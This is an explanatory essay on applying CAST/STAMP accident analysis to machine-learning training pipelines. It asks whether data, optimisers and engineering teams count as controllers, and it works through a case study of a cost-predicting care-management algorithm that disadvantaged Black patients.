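# Treating training data and the training pipeline as controllers in CAST accident analysis

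## How CAST explains an accident and how a learned component is made

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is a method for investigating why the arrangements that should have prevented an accident did not. An accident here is any loss the people affected find unacceptable, such as a death, an injury or a wrecked plant. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built CAST on her accident model, System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). The preface to the European STAMP Workshop and Conference's *Book of abstracts and presentations* (2024) dates STAMP to a paper she published two decades earlier.

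Some accidents now involve a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or rewards instead of writing it out as rules. Pedestrian detectors in cars and chatbots are examples. Much of what a learned component does in use follows from choices people made earlier about which data to collect, how to label them, what to reward, what to test and when to update. Some researchers have proposed including those earlier activities in the accident analysis as separate control loops. Whether that helps depends on what a control loop can explain and on what happens during training.

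### A control loop and how it goes wrong

In STAMP, losses result from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, whether or not a part has broken. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* includes accidents that come from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed".

Driving in traffic is an everyday example of control. The driver is the controller and the car is the controlled process. Pressing the brake pedal is a control action, and the brakes that carry it out are an actuator. The driver gets feedback through the windscreen and the speedometer and uses it to form a process model. This model is what the driver believes about the process at that moment, such as that the car is doing 80, the road is dry and the van ahead is still moving. The control algorithm is how the driver gets from those beliefs to an action, for example by braking whenever the gap drops below two seconds.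 All of this should enforce the safety constraint that the car keeps a safe distance from whatever is near it.

*Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment, and adds that a hazard is something designers can control. A car that is too close to the van is in a hazardous state, even if no crash follows. Designers can't control whether the van stops suddenly, but they can influence how closely the car follows it.

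A computer controller holds its process model in the program's variables and its control algorithm in code, while an organisation's process model and control algorithm are spread across people and documents. Controllers are arranged in levels, and each acts on the level below and receives reports from it. For example, a dispatcher sets a delivery driver's schedule, a company oversees the dispatcher, and a regulator oversees the company. This hierarchy is called the safety control structure. Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, uses "control" broadly enough to include policies, procedures and shared values as well as direct orders. In this broad sense, a labelling manual can count as a control.

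An inadequate control action, which Leveson and Thomas call an unsafe control action, can take four forms:

- It is missing: the driver does not brake when the van stops.
- It is present when it is unsafe: the driver brakes hard on sheet ice and the car spins.
- It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order: the driver brakes a second too late.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long: the driver lifts off the pedal before the car has slowed enough.

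Pressing a brake pedal is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, so an analyst has to write down the context along with the action.

### The five steps of CAST

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), one of the few applications of CAST to a trained model, divides the method into five steps. The steps are easier to follow on a conventional accident. Leveson's own example is the explosion of a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014, while operators were restarting it after a maintenance stop. It is a good example because little equipment failed. Leveson worked from the Dutch Safety Board's report.

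The analyst first assembles basic information by drawing the boundary of the system, naming the loss and the hazard, stating the constraint that should have held, and describing the events without assigning blame. At Moerdijk, operators were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene. It reacted with the catalyst pellets, which nobody had foreseen, and gas built up. An automatic protection system then closed the gas discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare that burns off waste gas. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it until the reactor burst. Leveson returned to the case in 2026 in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, where she stressed that the safety features worked as designed until the vessels themselves gave way.

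Next the analyst models the control structure as it stood at the time of the loss. For Moerdijk, the model covered the physical design, the process control system and its operators, Shell's management, and the Dutch regulators, with the actions each could take and the feedback each received.

The third step is to analyse each component, usually from the physical process upwards. For every controller, the analyst records its responsibilities, its inadequate control actions and the reasons for them. The Moerdijk operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, and they did not use the manual trip switches. Nobody had trained them to start up this plant. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart and took them for normal. No display showed how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was warming too slowly.

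The analyst then looks for flaws in the control structure as a whole, rather than in any single component. *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's handbook by the GitHub user joelparkerhenderson, lists communication, the company's safety information system, culture, economics and change over time. Change mattered most at Moerdijk. Scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but nobody repeated the tests after the catalyst's composition changed. Other Shell installations had already had similar incidents without an explosion, and Leveson could not tell from the official report whether the people who analysed Moerdijk's hazards knew about them.

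The last step is to create an improvement programme with recommendations, a person responsible for each, and a way to check later whether they worked. One control Leveson proposes is an indicator that would flag any change in the catalyst, because the original safety case was based on the assumption that the catalyst would not change.

### Looking back, looking forward, and asking why

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a related method that uses the same accident model as CAST, but analysts apply it before a loss. It has four steps: define the purpose of the analysis (the losses and hazards to prevent), model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the loss scenarios that could produce them. Thomas describes CAST as a way to find the inadequate control that caused a previous accident, and STPA as a way to find inadequate controls in a system. A CAST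 team therefore has to explain one actual accident from evidence, rather than list many possible scenarios as an STPA team does.

When an accident happens in a system that someone had already analysed with STPA, the scenario that CAST identifies should in principle be on the STPA list. If it is missing, the list was incomplete or the system changed after the analysis. If it is there, nobody put an effective control in place. The difference between the two methods matters for machine learning because most of the published work that puts training into a control structure uses STPA, and a plausible scenario on a list is much weaker evidence than an explained accident.

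In CAST the investigator also asks why each decision made sense to the person who made it. Leveson's premise is that, apart from a few sociopaths, people don't do things they think will lead to an accident. After an accident, the clue they missed looks obvious because everyone now knows it mattered. An investigator who writes that the operators "should have" stopped the reactor judges them but learns almost nothing about how to keep the next crew from doing the same. So the investigator looks for conflicting goals, unwritten rules, production pressure, and information that existed but wasn't visible to the person deciding. The same question applies to an engineer who picked a convenient dataset.

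*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, lists "root cause seduction", the temptation to stop at a single cause, among the common traps in investigations. According to the slides, a single cause gives people an illusion of control, they fix the symptom, and the same accident happens again.

It is hard to say how much better CAST does than an ordinary investigation. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, in groups of two to five, applied the method to two real events. The participants noted that most of what they found was absent from the official reports, including wrong engineering assumptions and the reasons behind people's unsafe actions. That is encouraging, but a CAST expert was available to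 help, the participants judged their own results, and no parallel groups analysed the same events with another method. Teams of about four or more gave the most consistent results, which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on who takes part.

### The standard causes

A causal factor is a condition that explains why an inadequate control action happened. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) sorts causes under four headings: the operation of the controller, actuators and controlled processes, coordination and communication among controllers and decision makers, and context and environment. Her later writing separates the controller's algorithm from its process model and from the feedback that keeps the model up to date. The table lists the resulting classes. Most of the examples come from her account of Moerdijk. The corroded tank and the drilling rig come from her introduction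 to CAST, and the example of the two operators is a textbook situation.

| Class of causal factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | The way of choosing actions does not suit the situation | Engineers had set up the process control system for normal running, and it did not stop the restart when pressure and temperature became unsafe |
| Process model | What the controller believes differs from the real state | Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst |
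| Feedback and sensors | Information is wrong, missing or late | The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hotspots |
| Actuators | A command has no effect | Remote-controlled valves did not respond remotely, and the fire kept people from closing them by hand |
| Controlled process | The process itself fails or has a design flaw | Water corrodes a tank until the metal can no longer hold the pressure |
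| Coordination and communication | Several controllers act on different pictures | Each of two operators assumes that the other has opened a valve |
| Context and environment | Surrounding pressures shape decisions | On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, pressure over time and profit led people to put off replacing the batteries of a safety device |

In a real accident, several of these link up. Thomas (2024) works through the crash of a spacecraft lander whose computer switched off the thrusters in mid-air. The command was wrong because the process model had the lander's state as "on the ground". The process model was wrong because of false feedback from the sensors, which had registered a touchdown when the legs vibrated as they unfolded. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describe a loss of this kind, in which the engines stopped 40 metres above the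 surface. During development, nobody had put the false signals into the software requirements, and the engineers had chosen to start that software early to even out the processor load.

An investigator can trace the crash to the command, the command to the code, and the code to a sentence missing from a requirements document. Leveson says that in most software-related losses today, the software does exactly what its developers intended, but the requirements were wrong or incomplete.

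### How engineers make a learned component

A learned component has code too, but the code is mostly general-purpose routines for multiplying numbers. The component's behaviour comes from a training pipeline, the sequence of data collection, labelling, training, evaluation, release and later updates. The simplest kind of pipeline is supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers supplied by people or taken from records. For example, a carmaker might want a model that detects from a camera image whether a pedestrian is in front of the car.

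Someone first has to decide what the model should predict. This takes judgment, for example about whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a person behind a parked van counts as a pedestrian. The team then collects data, in this case video from particular cars on particular roads in particular weather. Labellers mark the pedestrians in the images, following written instructions that settle some of the ambiguous cases and leave others to them.

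Many projects have no record of the quantity the team wants to predict, so the team uses a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. For example, a water company that wants to predict which pumps will fail may have records only of which pumps its crews repaired, and crews repair the pumps that somebody complained about.

With labels in hand, the engineers set some of the data aside for testing and train on the rest. The model is a function *f* with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written θ. Training looks for parameters that make this average small:

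(1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch between the model's output and the label. (Machine learning engineers call ℓ the loss function, which is unrelated to the losses in accident analysis.) The computer works out which small change in θ would lower the average penalty, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times. Information about roads and people enters the formula only through the images, the labels and the choice of penalty. If ℓ is the same for a missed pedestrian as for a false alarm, training gives no priority to avoiding missed pedestrians over avoiding false alarms.

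The team then evaluates the model by running it on the images set aside earlier and counting the misses and false alarms. These images normally come from the same collection as the training images, so both sets have the same gaps. If the fleet never drove at dusk, for example, the test will contain no dusk images. A good score is then little evidence of how well the model works at dusk, and the people reading the score may have nothing to alert them to this.

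At release, somebody decides the results are good enough and sets how the rest of the car will use the output. The model usually produces a number between 0 and 1, and an engineer picks the threshold above which the car treats the object as a pedestrian. After release, the carmaker may collect new images, retrain the model and send out an update. The updated model has different parameters throughout and can do worse on cases the old one handled well.

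Reinforcement learning changes where the data come from. There are no labelled answers. The model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, chooses actions in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a reward signal, a score that makes some of its outputs more likely and others less likely. Training raises the expected value of the summed rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy generates its own training data by acting, so a situation that it never gets into is one it never learns about. The designer of the simulator decides what can happen in that world, much as the people who collected the video decided what the pedestrian detector would see. The author of the reward function takes over the role of the labellers. That is a heavier job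 than it sounds, because the author has to put a number on everything that matters, including how much a near miss costs compared with a late arrival.

A language model of the kind behind a chatbot goes through several kinds of training in turn. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, so the text supplies its own labels and the main human choice is which text to include. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less data. Engineers commonly begin with supervised training on examples of good answers. Many developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the preferences. In the standard formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

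1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

with r the score that the reward model gives. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Other rewards can enter the sum as well, such as automatic checks of whether a program runs or clicks from users.

This adds a layer to the investigation, because the raters' preferences shape the reward model, which then shapes the chatbot. A habit of the raters can reach the public through these two rounds of training without anybody having written it down. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly after release, and they can change its behaviour without training by editing the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

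### What the system in use cannot explain

Suppose the car with the pedestrian detector hits somebody at dusk. An analyst who applies CAST to the car on the road can explain much of the accident. The braking computer did not issue a brake command, so the control action was missing. Its process model showed a clear road because the detector had returned a score of 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5. The camera was working, and the image was sharp enough for anyone to see the pedestrian.

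The next question is why the model output 0.3. With the lander, the next step down was a requirement. Here it is several million parameters, none of which is a rule about dusk. The analyst can report that the model gave a wrong output but cannot trace the cause any further within the car. "The detector misclassified the pedestrian" is true, but it is the same sort of statement as "the operator failed", which Leveson rejects because it attaches a pejorative word and gives no insight into why it happened.

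The earlier steps of the analysis are straightforward. Walsh and Schulker reviewed 100 incidents from a public database of AI harms and near misses and found 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards, none of them specific to AI. The most common losses were injury and property damage, often because a machine did not keep a minimum distance from something. They suggest that the unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them and the remedies may be specific to AI.

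Several different histories would leave the same trace in the car's logs. The fleet may never have filmed at dusk. It may have filmed plenty at dusk, but labellers were told to skip figures they could not make out clearly. An engineer may have raised the threshold from 0.25 after drivers complained about phantom braking. An update may have undone the previous model's good performance at dusk because nobody had kept a dusk test. More filming would fix only the first of these problems. To tell them apart, the analyst needs records that are not in the car: the list of data sources, the labelling manual, the evaluation reports and the record of who approved the update.

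## Which parts of a training pipeline can be controllers

Those records describe work that people did on the detector before any customer drove the car. To include that work in a CAST analysis, an investigator has to draw it as control loops, each with a controller. People often say that a model "learned it from the data", which suggests that the data set is the controller. Other candidates are the program that adjusts the parameters, the engineers who run it, their managers and a regulator.

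The choice of controller affects what the investigation can find out. An investigator can learn from asking an engineering team what it believed about the detector and what feedback it received, but those questions don't apply to a folder of images.

### Four conditions for control

Leveson takes four conditions for control from systems theory and calls them the goal, action, model and observability conditions. A controller must have a goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees. It must also be able to affect the process, contain or be a model of the process, and be able to find out the process's state.

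The conditions for being a controller are easy to meet. A thermostat meets all of them with a temperature sensor, a switch for the heating and a model that contains little more than the current and desired temperatures. So a data set or a computer program shouldn't be ruled out just because it lacks a mind.

The goal condition is narrower in a safety control structure, where the controller's goal is the safety constraint it has to enforce. A thermostat that keeps a chemical tank from overheating has such a goal, but one that keeps an office comfortable does not, even though it is also a controller.

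### The data set

The pedestrian data set arguably meets the action and model conditions, because its images and labels influence what the detector does and contain information about roads and people. But it has no goal of its own. The labels record the desired outputs, but they become a target only when a training program uses them as one. An engineer could use the same file to test a model, or reverse a sign in the program and train a detector to be wrong as often as possible. The data set also receives no feedback, since nothing in the file changes if the training goes badly.

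A regulator with no access to a developer's records also gets no feedback, but an investigator would still draw it as a controller because, unlike a data set, it could act on a report if it received one. In CAST, the regulator's lack of reports is a finding because the regulator lacked the means to carry out a responsibility it had been given, and nobody could give a data set that responsibility.

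Strictly speaking, a data set is something that controllers make, pass on or consult. When engineers start a training run on a set of images, the images are the content of a control action. For the manager of a labelling firm, the labelled images are the product of a controlled process, in which the labelling manual is the control and spot checks are the feedback. When cars send back video of moments when the driver overrode the system, the video is information about the world. The same file can have each of these roles in a different control loop, so the investigator has to say which loop a diagram shows.

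In an earlier accident, a typo in a data file caused the loss of a Milstar military satellite and its launcher. The file, a load tape, held values that the flight computer used to calculate its steering instructions. Leveson treats the information on the tape as part of the steering software's process model. In her account, the typo went undetected because each developer thought somebody else was testing the software with the actual tape, when nobody was.

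Another of Leveson's examples fits the strict reading poorly. She writes that the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger "did not adequately control propellant gas release", and a rubber ring has no goal either. But "a control" can also mean a safeguard that somebody put in place, such as a seal or a guard rail. A data set can be a control in this sense, for example if a carmaker adds thousands of dusk images so that the detector does not miss people at dusk. Leveson, however, also asks why the designers chose the O-ring and why nobody found the flaw during development.

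Training data are not a controller even in reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own data and the data change as training proceeds. The simulator responds to the policy, but it follows fixed rules and has no goal for how the policy should behave, so it is part of the controlled process. Some teams use a program that picks the next training examples according to the model's current errors. That program, rather than the examples it picks, is a controller because it meets all four conditions.

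### The gradient update as a control law

The optimiser is the program that changes the parameters during training. In its simplest form, it repeats one rule:

θ ← θ − η · g

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the average penalty at the current parameters, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. If raising a parameter would raise the penalty, the rule lowers that parameter. The training program has at least as many of the elements of a controller as a thermostat does. Its goal is a low penalty, its action is the change to θ, and its observation is the penalty and its slope on the training examples. Its model is the formula for the network, which the program uses to work out how each parameter affects the output.

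Control engineers also use such rules to run equipment. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) turns a rule of this kind into a feedback controller for a physical plant by replacing the plant's calculated output with its measured output.

The optimiser meets the narrower goal condition less easily, because it enforces a safety constraint only to the extent that somebody has written the constraint into the penalty. An investigator could reasonably draw it as a tool of the engineers, but drawing it as a controller helpfully prompts the investigator to ask what its goal was and who set it.

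A model with a single parameter shows how this loop can work perfectly and still give a wrong result. Suppose the model's only job is to output the weight of a standard crate. Every crate weighs 10 kg, but 30% of the records come from a worn scale that shows 7. With squared error as the penalty, the average penalty is

L(θ) = 0.7(θ − 10)² + 0.3(θ − 7)²

and its slope is

g = 1.4(θ − 10) + 0.6(θ − 7) = 2(θ − 9.1).

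Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The first step takes θ to 1.82 and the second to 3.28, and every step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 9.1. After 30 steps, θ is 9.09. θ settles at 9.1, the average of the records, because the slope there is zero.

Nothing in this loop failed. With a learning rate of 0.1, the control algorithm was sound, and the fault was in the labels, which came from outside the loop. With a learning rate of 1.1, θ would have jumped to 20.0, then to −4.0, and swung more widely at every step. An investigator would then have found a fault in the control algorithm.

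Leveson's classification of causes includes wrong or incomplete inputs from a higher level, which can make a controller go wrong. In 1994, for example, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighter pilots had new jam-resistant radios and a list of the aircraft types for which they should switch to the older mode. The list left out the Black Hawk, so the helicopter crews could not hear the fighter pilots.

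As with the dusk images, the engineers' test would not reveal the problem, because about 30% of the test records also come from the worn scale. The model's average squared error on the test set is 1.89, while a model that gave the correct weight would score 2.7 and look worse. Collecting ten times as many records from the same scales would not help, but weighing a few crates on a scale that somebody had checked would expose the error. Leveson states the general principle that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. CAST analysts would then ask why nobody checked the scale, or why the people who knew it was worn did not tell the engineers.

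### Data as a specification, and "data control"

Data arguably deserve a larger role than the strict reading allows. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda from the US National Academies, states that machine learning components "are specified by their training data". The academies conclude that a team should write requirements for what data to collect and how good they must be. Machine learning teams usually assume instead that the data have already been collected.

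In STAMP terms, the data would then specify the learned component's control algorithm when that component is a controller. The pedestrian detector only supplies information to the braking computer, so its data specify something closer to a sensor. This reading correctly implies that missing dusk images can play the same part in an accident as the sentence missing from the lander's requirements. It also directs the investigator to the person who should have asked for dusk images.

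But a specification is not a controller, and the training data are only part of the specification. If the engineers penalise the absolute error instead of the squared error, the crate model settles at 10, the median of the same records. It stays at 10 as long as fewer than half of the records come from the worn scale. In this example, the result therefore depends as much on the engineers' choice of penalty as on the data.

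*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) proposes the term "data control" for using control engineering concepts to analyse and monitor learned systems. The term does not mean that data acts as a controller, and the paper's method is neither CAST nor STPA. The method describes a system by the probability of each output given an input, and defines properties of this relation that engineers could specify and check. Robustness, for example, means that the relation stays the same across a stated range of conditions, such as different levels of sensor noise. Sensitivity means that the relation changes by about the required amount when something relevant changes, such as the behaviour of a child on the pavement.

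Ullrich and colleagues treat the data set as a record of the developers' assumption that the world will resemble their data. They propose a monitor that compares incoming inputs with the development data while the system is running and warns the rest of the system of a mismatch. The data set would supply the monitor's process model. This monitor might well have flagged the dusk images, but it would have missed the problem with the crates, because the inputs there were ordinary and only the labels were wrong. They also suggest comparing past predictions with what later turned out to be true, which could catch that kind of error. They leave building and evaluating the monitors to later work.

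### Three nested loops

The engineering team meets the four conditions in their ordinary sense. It has goals, it chooses the data and the penalty, and it sees test results. Its model has two parts because, as Leveson points out, developers rely on a model of the system they are designing and a model of the development process. The team may wrongly believe that the fleet filmed at dusk, or that another group checked the labels. It may also be wrong about what training does, as experiments with unforeseen training effects show.

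*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) includes such a team in an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. Data scientists are among the controllers, and their control action is to change the version of the language model or edit its prompts. One unsafe control action is to upgrade without a thorough analysis, which could happen if the data scientists rely on the new version's improvements and don't check how it works with the service that supplies the trail information. The scenario is plausible, but the analysts produced it with the help of a language model for an imagined extension of a real product, so it isn't evidence of how accidents happen. It does show that the control loops in one company may not include training. These data scientists choose between models that another company trained, and an investigator who wanted to know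 about the training data would have to ask that company.

Managers and regulators act on the engineers. Managers set budgets, deadlines and release criteria, and receive progress reports and risk assessments. A regulator can set standards or withhold certification. Leveson insists only on a suitable distribution of responsibility for safety across the whole structure, with or without government regulation.

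| Loop | Control actions | Feedback | Usual time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser over the weights | Small changes to the parameters | Penalty and its slope on a batch of examples | Seconds or less per step |
| Engineers over the training run | Choice of data, labels, penalty and learning rate; stopping or repeating the run | Learning curves, evaluation results | Hours to weeks |
| Management over the engineers | Deadlines, staffing, standards, approval of a release | Progress reports, risk assessments, incident reports | Weeks to years |

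The loops are nested because an action in an outer loop sets the goal or the inputs of the loop inside it. For example, engineers choose the penalty that the optimiser minimises, and management decides what counts as good enough for release, which becomes the engineers' goal.

The optimiser makes these decisions partly for speed, since no manager could approve every change to millions of parameters. Leveson describes delegation to lower levels as a common answer to time lags, and says it requires an explicit statement of the values to apply. The penalty is an extreme form of such a statement, because the optimiser gives no weight to anything that the penalty and the data leave out. An engineer with vague instructions could instead use common sense or ask for clarification.

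Three control loops are convenient, but an analysis can include more. *Feedback Control for Online Training of Neural Networks* (Zhao, Cerf and colleagues, 2019) describes one that sits between the optimiser and the engineers. The controlled process is an image-recognition network in training, the control signal is the learning rate, and the feedback is the network's average penalty on a test set. The paper treats the training data as a disturbance, an outside influence that upsets the process, because a new batch of images periodically replaces the old one. The best controller doubles the learning rate after each pass through the batch until the penalty rises. It then steps back and makes finer adjustments based on the penalty and its latest change. On one standard image set, the network came close to its final accuracy after 61 passes with this controller, compared with 130 for two simpler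 ones.

A program that adjusts training based on test-set results does a job that engineers often do by hand. An investigator should draw it as a separate controller if it could have contributed to the loss under investigation. For example, errors in the test labels would affect the training as well as the final score.

### The development side of STAMP

Leveson's general model of a safety control structure already accommodates loops of this kind. It consists of two hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it. In the development hierarchy, legislatures and regulators stand above company management, which stands above project management and the people who design, build and test the system. Standards, safety policy and test requirements go down the hierarchy, and hazard analyses and test reports come back up. Between the two hierarchies, developers tell operators what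 they assumed about how the system would be used, and operators send back problem reports and requests for changes.

A training pipeline fits easily into this structure. Data collection and training belong to implementation, and evaluation belongs to assurance. The fleet filmed only by day, and the carmaker should pass this on as an operating assumption to whoever relies on the detector. Leveson gives the example of heart pacemakers, whose developers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in the doctor's office while somebody programmed the device. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, and the original hazard analysis no longer held. Data sets carry similar assumptions, and often nobody has written them down.

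Leveson writes that the loops that enforce safety constraints are in place "during design, development, manufacturing, and operations", so analysing upstream loops may be a use of STAMP and not an extension of it. The optimiser is the hardest part to place. In her general model, people do the developing, and the automated controller is on the operations side, next to the physical process. Training puts an automated controller inside development, where it determines much of how the product will behave. This position is unusual, but the same four conditions apply.

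### When the model is frozen

It seems odd to call the training loop a controller once the carmaker has released the detector. The detector's parameters no longer change, no optimiser runs in the car, and the engineers may not be at work when the car fails to brake.

During a single drive, the parameters work like a plan that somebody made in advance. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes certain neural networks this way, those in which each layer adds a change to what it receives from the layer before. The paper treats the layers as successive moments in time and the weights as the control input at each moment. Training is then "an open-loop control design problem", in which the designer works out the whole series of inputs beforehand and no measurement corrects it along the way.

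Over a year, the carmaker does have a control loop, with complaints and crash reports as the feedback and each update as the control action. The engineers control the series of versions, not any one braking manoeuvre. The loop is slow and closes only if people monitor the detector in use and retrain it. If nobody does, the investigator can name the missing feedback as a causal factor.

The speed of the loop depends partly on how soon the correct answer is known. The National Academies point out that when a car predicts where other road users will go, their actual paths are available within seconds. Engineers can use those paths to correct the system's stated uncertainty while it is running. The pedestrian detector has no such check, so if it misses somebody and the car passes without hitting them, there may be nothing to mark the event as an error.

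While the slow loop runs, other controllers can act faster. Leveson notes that long delays may call for temporary controls on behaviour. The F-15 pilots could have talked to the helicopter crews if somebody had told them to use the older radio mode. After the first reports of missed pedestrians at dusk, a manager at the carmaker could restrict hands-free driving to daylight, without any retraining, until the next version of the detector is ready.

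## A care-management algorithm trained to predict cost

Walsh and Schulker applied CAST to a real algorithm whose training raises the same kind of question as that of the invented pedestrian detector. US hospitals used this commercial product to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future costs, but the hospitals took its scores as a measure of how much care each patient would need. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

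Matt Walsh and David Schulker are data scientists at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They took the case, Incident 124, from the public AI Incident Database, which they also used for their survey of 100 incidents. The facts come from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, published in *Science* in October 2019.

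### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex health needs. Patients in a programme get extra primary care appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited, and health systems use prediction tools to decide who should get one. By industry estimates, they apply commercial tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year.

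Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it had learned to predict. The inputs were a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developers had deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical expenditure in the following year.

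The hospital ranked patients by score. The system automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who received background data on them and considered whether the programme would help.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts can understate illness in patients who rarely see a doctor, but laboratory tests and vital signs also indicated that Black patients were sicker. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

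However, the algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and on discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors.

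A simplified formula shows why better predictions would not have helped. Suppose that a patient's yearly cost C depends on the number of conditions H and on a group's average spending per condition, k:

C = k · H

If two patients have the same predicted cost and the prediction is right, then H = C/k for both, so the patient from the group with the smaller k has more conditions. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't change this, because the difference is in the label.

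### Three invented patients

The following patients and numbers are invented. Ann and Beth are equally ill, but Beth has no car and missed many of her specialist appointments last year. Carl has fewer conditions than either of them but is on an expensive treatment. The model predicts next year's cost as $2,000 plus 80% of last year's, and the programme automatically selects anyone whose predicted cost is above $35,000.

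| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost last year | Predicted cost | Actual cost next year | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | $50,000 | $42,000 | $43,000 | Yes |
| Beth | 5 | $30,000 | $26,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Carl | 3 | $45,000 | $38,000 | $37,000 | Yes |

Every prediction is within $1,000 of the actual cost, so an engineer who compares the two columns has no reason to worry about Beth. If the model predicted the number of conditions instead, Ann and Beth would take the two places and Carl would lose his, because changing the label does not add places.

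The cost gap between Ann and Beth is far wider than the average gap in the study, but a much smaller gap can put a patient close to the threshold below it. In the real system, a patient like Beth would probably have scored above the 55th percentile, and her doctor could still have enrolled her.

### What a different label changes

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training three models of their own on the hospital's data. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

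| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models perform respectably by the usual standards, and each selects a group with a large share of the costs and the illness. They differ much more in which patients they select, and the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last.

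The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which are not available when a model makes its predictions, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

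After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost and kept the rest of the model as it was. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### The CAST analysis

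Walsh and Schulker presented their analysis in March 2025, with Tim Davison as a third author, and again that September with almost no changes. They define the loss as loss of life or injury. The hazard is that the system did not enrol high-risk patients in the care programme, and the safety constraint is that it must enrol them.

The loss is less certain than the hazard. Obermeyer and colleagues measured how ill patients were at each score, but not what happened to those who missed a place in the programme. They also ran checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on patients' health measures in the same year, which would have distorted the comparison. Such programmes have a good reputation for improving patients' health, so injury is a reasonable inference. But unlike an analysis of a reactor explosion, this one does not explain an injury to any identified person.

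The control structure has five parts: administrators, machine learning engineers, the algorithm, doctors and patients. Administrators approve or reject the use of the model. The algorithm enrols patients or refers them to doctors, who can also enrol and release them. Clinical data provide feedback.

The diagram also has the labels "Training" and "Historic claims", and its key lists controllers, control actions and feedback. The natural reading is that training is the engineers' control action on the algorithm and the claims are their feedback about patients. Walsh and Schulker assign responsibilities to the administrators, the engineers, the algorithm and the doctors, but not to training or the claims. This fits the view that a data set is not a controller.

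If the claims are feedback, they resemble the worn scale in the crate example, except that the scale registered wrong weights, while the claims could record every payment correctly. The error is in treating payments as a measure of illness. Auditing the claims for accuracy would miss this error. To find it, somebody would have to compare the claims with patients' health.

Walsh and Schulker then go through the four controllers:

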